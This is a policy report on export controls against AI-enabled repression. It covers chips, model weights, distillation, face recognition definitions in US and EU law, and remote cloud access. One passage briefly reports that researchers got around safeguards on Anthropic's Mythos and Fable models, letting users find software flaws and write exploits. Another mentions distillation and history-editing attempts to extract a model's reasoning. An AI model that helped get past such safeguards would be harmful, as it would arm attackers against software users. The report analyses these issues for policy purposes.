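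Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, though its prospects were good. Party leaders planned to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December. That day the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Senator Jim Banks was still pressing for a vote a few days later (Prokerala, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law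 now*, 2026).

Location verification would help BIS find smuggled H100s. It would do much less to curb repression, because a chip that a police force bought legally would be at its approved location.

CNAS describes two other mechanisms that restrict how a chip works. One limits fast communication between chips so that a buyer cannot join thousands of them to train a frontier model, but face recognition would run as before. The other makes the chip stop or slow down unless the owner keeps renewing a digital licence. A supplier could in principle refuse to renew an abusive police force's licence, but only if it knew which chips the police were using and for what. Customers everywhere would also have to accept hardware that a foreign company, or its government, could switch off.

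## Can export controls hold back AI models?

A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. The United States has twice tried to restrict exports of models. It never enforced the first restriction, a January 2025 rule, and withdrew the second, a June 2026 order, within three weeks. Both applied to the most powerful models available, but face recognition and most censorship can run on much weaker ones.

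### How existing law classifies a model

Export law has no separate category for AI. According to SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann, algorithms, training data and trained weights may each count as "software" or as "technology", meaning technical information.

Software needs a licence if a control list describes it, or if its developer "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning that the item depends on it for the performance or functions that put it on the list. The American definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces that wording back to at least 1996, so it was not written with today's AI in mind.

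Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of labelled images of tanks so that a listed military sensor can recognise them. The model's weights could well be "required" for that sensor. A model trained on everyday photographs might also work in the sensor, but it would work equally well in a supermarket camera that checks for empty shelves. An exporter could reasonably conclude that this second model was not specially designed for the sensor and needs no licence.

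Face recognition models fall outside the controls because both tests depend on a listed item, and the Wassenaar lists have no entry for face recognition systems. Brockmann suggests adding one.

Even a clear classification would be hard to enforce. Customs officers never see a model that an exporter sends over the internet, so authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers and companies may not realise that they are exporters.

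### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It mainly covered chips, but it also created control-list entry 4E091 for model weights. The White House (2025) named "human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance" among the dangers of powerful AI in its explanation of the rule.

The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Operations in later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total (Faegre Drinker, 2025). BIS used this threshold as a rough measure of a model's ability and was expected to raise it over time, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025).

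The rule exempted open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. It also exempted closed models, whose weights are private, if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. Each strong open release would therefore have exempted some closed models.

The developer of a closed model that remained covered would have needed a licence to send its weights anywhere in the world. An exception allowed transfers to companies based in 18 close US partners, such as Britain and Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have refused applications for other recipients. The control also covered weights trained abroad on controlled chips, and *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) specified that fine-tuning a model did not exempt it. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of this claim to jurisdiction, let alone accept it.

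The rule's most direct protection against repression was in its guidelines for data centres. Operators who wanted standing permission to import advanced chips had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection. The criteria for 4E091 included no comparable test of purpose. They depended on how much computation was used to train a model and whether its weights were published.

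Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in force because the department had not finished rescinding it. BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Because the rule was never enforced, nobody can say from experience how well its control on weights would have worked.

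Critics had expected the rule to backfire. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that its exemption for published weights gave countries outside the favoured group a reason to build on open models, many of them Chinese. This objection is mostly about American influence. The larger problem for curbing repression is that the exemption let police download the same models.

### The 2026 order against Anthropic

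On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, allowing users to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The publicly reported grounds for the order were hacking and foreign military intelligence, not domestic repression.

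The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that particular exports need a licence. It often sends such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it applied to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality.

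On 26 June the department exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, after Anthropic agreed to security conditions, according to DW. Meanwhile, an American customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown considered it new for the department to treat a model itself as a controlled item and to treat remote access as an export.

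With the order withdrawn and 4E091 gone, the United States had no general control on model weights by early December 2026. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could still create one quickly through a temporary category on the control list for items it has not yet classified.

An earlier bill in Congress, the ENFORCE Act, would have given BIS broader powers to control AI systems that pose a serious security risk or could "foreseeably be modified" to do so. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that this wording could include ordinary face recognition in airports, shops and banks. A more recent bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would instead promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

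### Copying, publication and distillation

An export control on model weights works only while the developer keeps them secret. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The Diffusion Rule's security guidelines required special precautions for any connection through which someone could extract a controlled model's weights in six months or less. A leak of about 43 kilobytes a second, roughly the data rate of high-quality streamed music, would extract a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in that time.

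Face recognition models are small. The 100-layer version of ArcFace takes up about 250 megabytes, so an engineer could carry it to a customer on almost any memory stick.

Once a developer publishes a model, police can download it, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. American Action Forum reports that research institutes linked to the Chinese military built an intelligence tool on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. A ban on future releases would leave existing models available and would not bind Chinese developers who disregard American jurisdiction.

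Those developers now supply very capable models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as "near-frontier" in performance and their release as a deliberate, state-backed strategy. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Even a perfectly enforced control on closed weights would therefore delay a police force that can use any openly available model by only a few months.

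A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many prompts, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The answers are ordinary text, so an export control on weights does not cover them.

The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar complaint in July. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so its account of how much they gained deserves some caution.

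For a censor, distillation could be cheap. Suppose an official wants a small model that recognises complaints about local government. The official could send 100,000 sample posts to a stronger model, ask it to label each one and train the small model on the results. At 300 tokens a request, including instructions, and an assumed $5 per million tokens, the 30 million tokens would cost $150. A social media company sorting customer complaints might send very similar requests, so the stronger model's provider would have trouble spotting the censor.

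Companies can make large-scale distillation harder. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced new safeguards, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). By then, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) calls for such listings and supports a pending bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Another bill would have a federal agency write guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). These measures might protect a frontier developer's lead, but a censor who needs only 100,000 labels could stay well below the volume that looks suspicious.

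### Does repression need a frontier model?

The Diffusion Rule's threshold provides a useful comparison. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token it learns from. For a face recognition model, the equivalent is six operations for every multiply-accumulate it performs on an image. ArcFace performs about 12 billion of these per face. If a developer trains it on 17 million photographs and goes through the whole set 20 times, the total is:

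6 × 12 billion × 17 million × 20 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

The table includes three language models. Two are the sizes from the earlier example of a censor, each assumed to be trained on 15 trillion tokens. The third is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to build R1. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Model | Training operations | Fraction of the 10²⁶ threshold |
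|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 100 layers | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1/4,000,000 |
| Language model, 7 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1/160 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/30 |
| Language model, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/16 |

These figures are rough, but even a tenfold error would leave the face recognition model far below the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover models that students train for coursework.

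Police bureaus say they already use DeepSeek's model on case files, although they may be exaggerating. Better models could still make repression worse. They might, for example, replace many of the human reviewers that Chinese censorship companies rely on. A government might also use a frontier model to investigate thousands of people at once, following leads across their messages and bank records, which now takes trained officers.

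Export controls on closed weights could delay such uses if the police needed abilities that no open model yet had. The delay might matter during a crackdown or an election, but it would be short as long as open models remained only months behind. A government that already had a simpler system could keep using it in the meantime.

### Who else would lose access?

A human rights group in Belarus might run an open-weight model on a laptop to translate witness statements, which avoids sending witnesses' names to a foreign company or over a network that the state monitors. A control that stopped developers from publishing such models would take away this protection, while the Belarusian police could afford to buy a model elsewhere.

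The June order showed that a control on closed models can harm people it isn't aimed at. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban on foreign nationals applied wherever they were, and the resulting shutdown cut off Americans too. It lasted less than three weeks, but a permanent requirement would probably lead companies to leave countries where checking customers costs more than the business is worth. Those may well include countries where journalists and dissidents have few alternatives.

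Researchers would face a problem similar to the one security specialists had with intrusion software, because sharing a controlled model with a foreign student can be a deemed export. American Action Forum points out that universities carry out 46% of basic research in the United States and would need licences for many of their students. Large companies can better afford lawyers, so more AI research might move out of universities.

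Requiring a licence to publish model weights could also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech, but recommends building safeguards into any licensing system either way. A rule that exempts publication avoids most of this dispute.

### Models and datasets made for surveillance

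Regulators could instead target models and datasets built for surveillance. Officials can rarely tell from a general-purpose model what a customer will do with it, but they can sometimes tell from labelled data. To train a model to distinguish Uyghur faces from Han Chinese ones, for example, a developer needs photographs labelled with each person's ethnicity. Brockmann argues that a developer's intentions become clearer as they choose what data to collect and how to label it, and that officials can use these choices to judge whether a model was made for a controlled purpose.

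This approach would work better if face recognition systems were on the control lists. Brockmann suggests that a new entry could include technical details to help exporters classify the associated data and models. A regulator might, for example, specify models trained to sort people in street footage by ethnicity. Exporters and officials could then both examine the training labels and the model's outputs as evidence. Brockmann acknowledges that the controls would still not cover an off-the-shelf face recognition model, even if a police force used it in the same system.

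Ethnicity labels do not always indicate a repressive use. FairFace, a public dataset of about 108,000 photographs, assigns faces to seven racial groups so that developers can test whether their systems work worse for some groups than others. An export control on ethnicity labels would need an exemption for such testing.

The harder problem is that the purpose-built part may be very easy to make. ArcFace already describes each face with 512 numbers. A basic classifier that sorts those descriptions into two ethnic groups needs only 513 values, one weight for each number and a constant. Given enough labelled photographs, an engineer could train it on a laptop in minutes. It might make many mistakes, but the authorities in Xinjiang were willing to detain people based on unreliable results.

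Police may not need to import labelled training data. Chinese identity cards carry a photograph and the holder's ethnicity, so the authorities already have a far larger dataset than any foreign supplier could offer. Brockmann notes that arms makers often prepare their own training data, which makes a model's purpose easier to establish. But if a police force prepares its own data and trains the model at home, neither crosses a border, so export controls don't apply to them.

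Foreign data could matter more for languages with few speakers. Commercial models handle Uyghur badly, and a university abroad might have transcribed recordings that would help the Chinese police monitor phone calls. The recordings could also help Uyghurs in exile produce subtitles, dictionaries and translation software. A general ban on sharing them would harm the community it was meant to protect, so a regulator would do better to base restrictions on who receives the recordings than on their language.

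A control on purpose-built models would still have some use against companies that sell them abroad. A European or American company that wanted to sell an ethnicity classifier to foreign police would need a licence, and officials could refuse it without cutting off hospitals, banks or phone makers. The control would be most useful against customers who lack the engineers or labelled photographs to build a classifier themselves.

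## Can surveillance software be defined tightly enough to control?

In 2024 the United States and the European Union each tried to describe the surveillance software they wanted to control. In July, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adding face recognition systems to the Commerce Control List. In October, the EU published guidelines on the catch-all control for unlisted cyber-surveillance items in Article 5 of its Dual-Use Regulation.

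The American definition clearly covers the system in the running example, which matches faces from a city's 10,000 street cameras. Read literally, it also covers some programs that sort family photographs, and it misses most of a police data platform like the one in Xinjiang. The European definition fits the data platform better but may not cover the city's system, because people can see the cameras. Only the European control is in force, because BIS has not adopted the American proposal.

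### The two definitions

The American proposal, published in the Federal Register, would have changed three entries on the control list. Entry 3A981 already covers polygraphs and automated fingerprint systems, and BIS wanted to add "facial recognition systems" and the components specially designed for them. Entry 3D980 would have covered software for matching faces, and 3E980 would have covered the related technology.

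Article 5 has no such list of products, so the exporter has to decide whether a product is a cyber-surveillance item and then whether the buyer intends to use it for repression.

| Question | US proposal | EU Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the product do? | Identifies people by their faces | Monitors, extracts, collects or analyses data from information and telecommunication systems |
| What did its developer design it for? | Face recognition | Covert surveillance of people, as the main purpose |
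| What falls outside? | Detecting faces, and checking a claimed identity | Purely commercial uses, such as billing, marketing and network security |
| Which destinations count? | Most countries outside NATO | Everywhere outside the EU |
| When does the buyer's purpose matter? | When officials decide on the licence | Before any licence requirement arises |

The American definition relies on a distinction engineers already make. Detection finds a face in a picture. Authentication compares the face with one stored record to check that a person is who they claim to be. Identification searches many records to find out who someone is. BIS wanted to control identification, which the police need to pick a stranger out of a crowd.

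BIS described its target as systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", but those words appear only in its explanation of the proposal, not in the entries exporters would have used to classify their products. Suppose a company sells a program that groups family photographs by who is in them. The program compares each face with many others and does not control access to anything. Under the software entry's wording, the company might need a licence to sell it in Brazil, although such programs were clearly not BIS's target.

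The exclusions also differ between hardware and software. The hardware entry excludes authentication in general, but the software entry excludes a program only if it is "solely" for detection, or for authentication that gives someone access to "personal devices or facilities". A bank's program for checking a new customer's face against an identity card gives access to an account, which is neither a device nor a facility, so the software exclusion doesn't cover it. BIS could have fixed this with a few words, and it had asked for public comments partly to find such problems.

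### Does the surveillance have to be secret?

Under the EU guidelines, a product is a cyber-surveillance item only if its developer's main purpose was covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Surveillance is covert when people cannot objectively expect it. Cameras that film people in public places are not cyber-surveillance items, even if they have high resolution, but a system that combines cameras with AI or "big data" technology could be one.

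Under the guidelines, surveillance in public places can count as covert even when the cameras are visible, if the authorities use the data for a purpose that people do not know about. For example, a commuter may assume that a camera is there to deter thieves, while the police use it to record who attends a mosque.

SIPRI nevertheless found it hard to see how face recognition using publicly visible cameras could meet the test. In the running example, the seller could point out that the cameras are in plain view and that the police plan to put up signs about face recognition. The signs would strengthen the case that the system is not covert, but they would not help people who have to walk past the cameras to get to work.

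BIS had already rejected the distinction between consensual and secret systems, partly because cameras can be small and easy to hide. The same matching program works whether the camera is on a lamp post or behind a mirror. Under a test based on concealment, the developer would therefore have to answer a question that the buyer may decide.

When the European Commission consulted on draft guidelines, CDT Europe, a digital rights group, raised the more basic objection that visible surveillance also violates human rights, since people may be afraid to join a protest if they know cameras could identify them. Human Rights Watch (2024), in joint comments with nine other groups on the American proposal, gave the example of Yulia Zhivtsova, an English teacher in Russia. Police scanned her face on a metro platform and matched it to a picture from an anti-war protest a month earlier. Another protest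 was taking place that day, and although she had not planned to go, the police held her for several hours to keep her away.

The final guidelines kept the covertness test, and their drafters had little choice, because the regulation itself uses the word "covert". The test keeps the control from covering shop cameras and routine network monitoring. But it depends on whether people can notice the surveillance, while the danger to someone like Zhivtsova comes from what the police do after they identify her.

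### What does the exporter have to know?

A European exporter that is "aware" of an intended abuse must notify its national authority, which then decides whether the sale needs a licence. Under the guidelines, awareness means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so a theoretical risk is not enough. The exporter must still take steps to assess the risk, so it cannot choose to stay ignorant.

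The authority can require a licence on weaker evidence, namely that the items "may be" intended for such a use. This helps only if officials learn of the sale beforehand, and they rely heavily on exporters to tell them.

CDT Europe warned that the awareness test created a loophole. If the Chinese government, for example, told an exporter that it had a legitimate use in mind, the exporter could treat the risk of abuse as theoretical, despite China's record of mass surveillance. The group wanted the guidelines to link awareness directly to the situation in the destination country.

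The final version partly does this. Exporters should find out about human rights in the destination and how the buyer plans to use the product. An obvious relationship between the buyer and an abusive government is a "red flag" that calls for closer checks. But the standard is still positive knowledge. A company selling to the city police may know that the force has arrested peaceful protesters, but not that it will use this system to find them. Its lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company has no duty to notify anyone.

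The American proposal would have avoided this problem because the licence requirement did not depend on what the exporter knew about the buyer. The exporter would have classified the product, looked up the country and applied. Officials, with access to intelligence that a software company lacks, would then have considered the risk to human rights. But harmless customers would also have had to wait for licences. BIS expected fewer than 200 extra applications a year from the whole proposal, which also covered sales to foreign security agencies. That estimate seems low if the software entry extended to photo album software.

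According to SIPRI, European exporters and authorities had made only limited use of Article 5 by October 2024. SIPRI thought that many exporters did not know how to apply it. Businesses had asked for practical examples after seeing the draft guidelines in March 2023, but the final version contained no case studies. SIPRI suggested that officials, the European Parliament and rights groups develop some together, based on real or fictional sales. The regulation requires the Commission to evaluate the control after 10 September 2024. Any evaluation will have to interpret the small number of cases carefully, because companies may have dropped risky sales, failed to recognise them or had none to report.

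More licence applications would not necessarily lead to more refusals. CDT Europe cites a European Parliament committee's finding that Greece admitted licensing the company Intellexa to sell its Predator spyware to repressive governments, including those of Madagascar and Sudan. Greece issued two export licences to Intellexa on 15 November 2021, after the new regulation had come into force. Spyware was already on the EU's control list, so the licences did not result from a gap in the definition.

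### The same products under both definitions

The table applies the definitions to seven products to show where they differ. For the EU, it covers only whether each product is a cyber-surveillance item. For the control to apply, the exporter would still need to know about an intended abuse or hear about it from the authorities.

| Product | US proposal | EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| Phone that unlocks for its owner | Not covered: authentication for a personal device | Not covered: the owner takes part |
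| Airport gate that compares a traveller with a passport photo | Probably not covered: authentication | Not covered: the traveller can see the check |
| Airport gate that also searches a list of wanted people | Covered: identification | Doubtful: the main purpose is border control |
| Ordinary street camera | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software that finds a person's face in stored video | Covered | Possibly covered, if designed for covert surveillance |
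| Police data platform without face recognition | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The city's live face recognition system | Covered | Unclear |

The phone is easy to classify under either definition, and so is the car that opens when it recognises its driver. Carmakers had raised that case with BIS in 2020, and BIS responded by excluding authentication, mentioning cars by name in its explanation. Carmakers might still have wanted the software entry itself to mention cars, because "personal devices or facilities" does not obviously include a vehicle.

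Airport systems are harder to classify because a small addition can make them subject to control. A gate that compares each traveller with one passport photograph performs authentication. If the airport adds a search for 500 wanted people, the same gate also performs identification, and an American supplier would need a licence to sell it in, say, Kenya. The licence requirement could delay a useful security measure, though BIS's human rights policy would normally favour such an application. BIS also said of its companion control on security agencies that it did not want to disrupt supplies needed to protect lives at airports and stations. Reviewing the application would let officials ask who was on the wanted list.

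Exporters made a wider objection in 2020, warning that lists of technology can quickly become obsolete and that broad lists can stifle innovation and weaken American companies. The American definition is less likely to become obsolete than a chip threshold, because software that identifies people will still fit the definition when it gets faster. Breadth is the more serious problem, because many harmless products also identify people.

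A television archive may use face-matching software to find old footage of a politician, and the police can use the same program after a demonstration to find everyone who was there. The American entry covers sales to both buyers unless they are in an exempt country. The European definition would probably leave out a program designed for broadcasters, even if the police later bought it. A program that searches video for a red coat could escape the American entry because it does not match faces, although the police might use it to track a protester across cameras to her home.

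The largest gap in the American proposal is the data platform. Xinjiang's police platform got only some of its data from face recognition, so the proposed entry would not have covered the rest of that system unless the seller included the matching software in the package.

Such a platform fits the European definition much better. It analyses data from information systems, and a driver buying petrol has no reason to expect the purchase to prompt a police interview. More general software is difficult to classify. Police analysts use software like i2, which IBM's agents sold in China, to map connections between people, but banks use similar software to investigate fraud. An exporter could argue that covert surveillance was only one of the software's several purposes.

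Whether EU law covers the city's live system may also depend on where the software identifies people, even though this makes no difference to the person in the street. The definition covers data from "information and telecommunication systems", and the guidelines specifically mention software that analyses stored video. If the police send every frame to a central server, the matching software arguably takes its data from such a system. But if a smart camera identifies people by itself, the seller may argue that the product is only a camera.

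### What became of the American proposal?

BIS seems to have abandoned the face recognition controls without announcing it. In August 2026, the online copy of its proposal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) was still labeled "Proposed Rule" and showed 17 public comments.

The Commerce Department's regulatory agendas, which list rules in progress, are consistent with this. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) highlights the companion proposal on military and intelligence agencies from the spring 2025 agenda, but not the face recognition proposal. In a mid-2026 summary of a later agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the companion proposal was still due within a year, but the face recognition proposal did not appear among the pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules.

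It is less clear whether BIS formally withdrew the face recognition proposal. An earlier summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists a withdrawn proposal to add and remove items controlled for crime-control reasons. That sounds like the same proposal, but Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024) shows two similar entries on the 2024 agenda, one for human rights controls and the activities of Americans and one for crime controls on the list. The July 2024 proposal contained elements of both, so BIS may have withdrawn only a leftover entry.

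Other surveillance technology lost priority along with face recognition. BIS had aimed to introduce controls on certain telecommunications surveillance systems in July 2025, after discussions with other countries, but by mid-2026 the department listed those controls among its long-term actions, with no rule expected for at least a year. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of this period and attributes this partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

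A future government could revive the proposal fairly quickly, since BIS noted in 2024 that the law did not require it to consult the public on these controls. That government would be wise to rewrite the entries first.

### Could a better entry close the gaps?

Adding face recognition systems to the Wassenaar control lists, as SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann suggests, would give exporters in every member state the same description to work from.

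Such an entry would change EU policy as well. SIPRI points out that the surveillance tools on the EU's control list are made specifically for police and intelligence agencies, and that governments have been unwilling to list tools with genuine civilian uses. It also thinks political divisions among Wassenaar members make a new entry for phone-hacking tools unlikely in the near future. An entry for face recognition would meet the same obstacle. Individual countries can still act on their own, and Germany and Spain already have national controls on systems that store surveillance data for later use by police and intelligence agencies.

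Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted a broader American export control entry for "remote biometric identification". It would cover tools that pick one person out of a group by any bodily characteristic, such as gait, voice or eyes. Suppliers could not avoid the control by selling gait recognition, and the entry would keep the useful distinction between identification and authentication. But the groups also included "personal appearance", which could extend the entry to ordinary video searches for clothing. The entry would still not cover a data platform that works from identity numbers.

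The entry could also be restricted by scale. *Fingerprint Analysis Equipment*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance on the existing fingerprint entry, offers a partial precedent. It describes the target as automated systems that let police compare prints with a database of potentially millions. A face recognition entry might similarly cover only systems that can search for a million people or handle 1,000 cameras at once. That would exclude the software used for family photo albums and in most shops.

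However, a program that searches 10,000 faces on a laptop can often search 10 million on a larger server, so a regulator controlling software by scale would have to rely on limits that the seller had built in and the buyer could perhaps remove. Such a control could also miss small-scale repression, since police who want to follow 200 journalists need a list of only 200 faces.

An entry modeled on Wassenaar's network surveillance entry could cover only systems that combine live matching, links to identity records and police alerts. It would cover the city's system but not the television archive, the family album or the ordinary airport gate. This is probably the best of these options, though it deliberately excludes searches of stored protest footage. A second entry could cover platforms that combine several kinds of personal records and flag people for investigation. Tax authorities and fraud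 investigators also use such platforms, so the regulator would have to limit the entry to sales to police and security agencies.

None of these versions separates a lawful police force from an abusive one, so officials would still have to decide each application based on the customer.

### Relabelling, modular sale and downloads

Relabelling helps a seller more under the European definition. A company could advertise its face-matching program as a tool for counting returning visitors in shopping centres and delete every reference to the police from its brochures. The EU guidelines treat marketing a product for covert surveillance as a red flag, so changing the marketing would remove one piece of evidence about the program's main purpose. Officials who knew to ask could still examine design documents and early sales.

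Relabeling a product would do little to help a seller avoid the American entry, because officials could run the program and see whether it identified people. But the entry works this way because it is broad, so it also covers photo album software. If BIS moved the words "mass-surveillance and crowd scanning" into the entry, it would exclude the photo albums but also give sellers a reason to describe their products differently.

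Selling a system in parts is a more serious problem for both. The city police could buy one program that finds faces and another that turns each face into 512 numbers, store the results in a database, and hire a local contractor to write the alerts. The American proposal excludes the face finder. The maker of the second program could argue that it falls outside the entry, which refers to "analysis and matching", because it analyses faces but does not match them. The database is a general-purpose product of the kind that online shops use to find similar items.

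The American test for "specially designed" can release a component or program from control if the developer's records show that it was made for use with both controlled and uncontrolled products. A company that had developed one matching engine for phones and police cameras might try to avoid control this way.

European exporters have to consider whether their product could become part of an abusive system, and they should treat an order for parts to help set up or customise a system known for such abuse as a red flag. Yet SIPRI notes that the component itself would still need to be specially designed for covert surveillance to count as a cyber-surveillance item. The guidelines widen this gap because a whole system may count as a cyber-surveillance item even when its cameras do not. If a contractor assembles the system inside the buyer's country, nobody exports the whole system.

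Police who buy the parts of a surveillance system separately need someone to make them work together, and a force without skilled engineers may end up with a slow or unreliable system. Export controls on the finished product therefore matter more in countries that rely on a foreign company for the entire project than in those with their own software industry.

All of these methods are harder to detect when software is downloaded, because downloads bypass customs officers, as they do for models. Trade statistics are little help either. Human Rights Watch and its partners found that face recognition products had no clear code in American export records and would probably fall under a general category for storage media or electrical machines. They asked BIS to publish aggregated licence data every six months, because its latest reports covered 2022 and often grouped different technologies together.

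Integration software should still be easier to trace than a model file. A project on the scale of the city's system usually involves a tender, a contract, months of testing and payments to the supplier. These leave records that investigators can use even if the program crossed the border in seconds. They would have less evidence if the supplier kept the program on its own servers and had the police upload their video.

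## Can services and cloud access be controlled?

If a company runs a face-matching program on its own servers and a police force uploads video to it, the company can end the service within minutes, whereas it could not take back a program it had sold. While the service runs, the company also has records of who the customer is and how much computing the customer uses. Services therefore look like a promising target for export controls. However, export law was written for products, and an officer who logs in to a foreign server receives only the program's answers.

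What a supplier knows, and what the customer loses when supply stops, depends on the service.

| Service | What the supplier can usually see | What happens when supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Who pays, how many chips run and for how long | The system halts until the customer moves it elsewhere |
| Hosted model | The requests and the answers, unless it has promised not to look | The customer loses the model at once, because it never had the weights |
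| Customisation and installation | The customer's plans and often its records | An unfinished project stalls, but a finished one keeps running |
| Maintenance and updates | Faults, and sometimes the live system | The system keeps running but gradually becomes less reliable |

### Why is logging in not an export?

American export controls apply when someone ships a chip abroad or sends a program there, including by offering it for download. In January 2009, and again in 2014, BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to these rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS also considered that hosting software for a foreign user was not an export if the program stayed on an American server and the user could not download it or receive any code, licence key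 or controlled technology.

This would have left a large gap in the face recognition controls that BIS proposed in 2024. An American company would have needed a licence to send its matching program to the police in Egypt. But without a licence, it could probably have hosted the same program on servers in Virginia, let the police upload their video and sent back a list of names.

The Commerce Department departed from this view in June 2026, when it treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's models as an export, but it withdrew that order within three weeks. Governments can restrict services under other laws. US sanctions, which the Treasury administers, ban most services to a few countries, including Iran and North Korea. Export controls are meant to be more selective, so they need a way to distinguish the Egyptian police from an Egyptian bank that uses the same cloud.

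### What does the November 2026 rule cover?

In its November 2026 rule, BIS regulated the chips in the data centre rather than declaring cloud computing an export. Following Executive Order 14434, BIS writes "super intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else writes AI. The chips the rule covers are the ones that earlier rules called AI chips.

An exporter now needs a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to a company based in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to a subsidiary of one. BIS decides each application case by case. The requirement also applies after the sale. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for local customers and later rents a significant share of them to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence for the change. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies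 even if the current owner took no part in the original sale.

"Significant" means more than 12 million in combined total processing performance (TPP), either at one data centre or across linked ones. Data centres count as linked if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An H200 chip has a TPP of 15,840, so 758 of them exceed the limit.

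Data centres that were already supplying this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also made claims about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims open to challenge.

The separate licence requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil targets smuggling. American-owned companies can avoid it by submitting monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

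The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems is awkward for a policy against censorship. Baidu's moderation software limits the spread of some posts, and a recommender system can do much the same by ranking them lower. Most of the computing behind a social media feed is unrelated to politics, but the exemption may also cover computing used for political censorship.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

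Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule applies only when chips are exported, and these chips stay in the country. They expect more legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access itself.

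### Would the city police reach the threshold?

In the running example, the police's 13 H200s add up to less than 2% of the limit. Even the censor's 330 H200s, with a combined TPP of 5.2 million, add up to less than half of it.

A larger customer could divide its work between unlinked data centres and stay under the limit at each. Dividing the work would seriously handicap a company training a frontier model, but it would hardly affect the police, who could send the northern districts' camera feeds to one data centre and the southern districts' to another. They could also rent T4s, which the rule does not cover.

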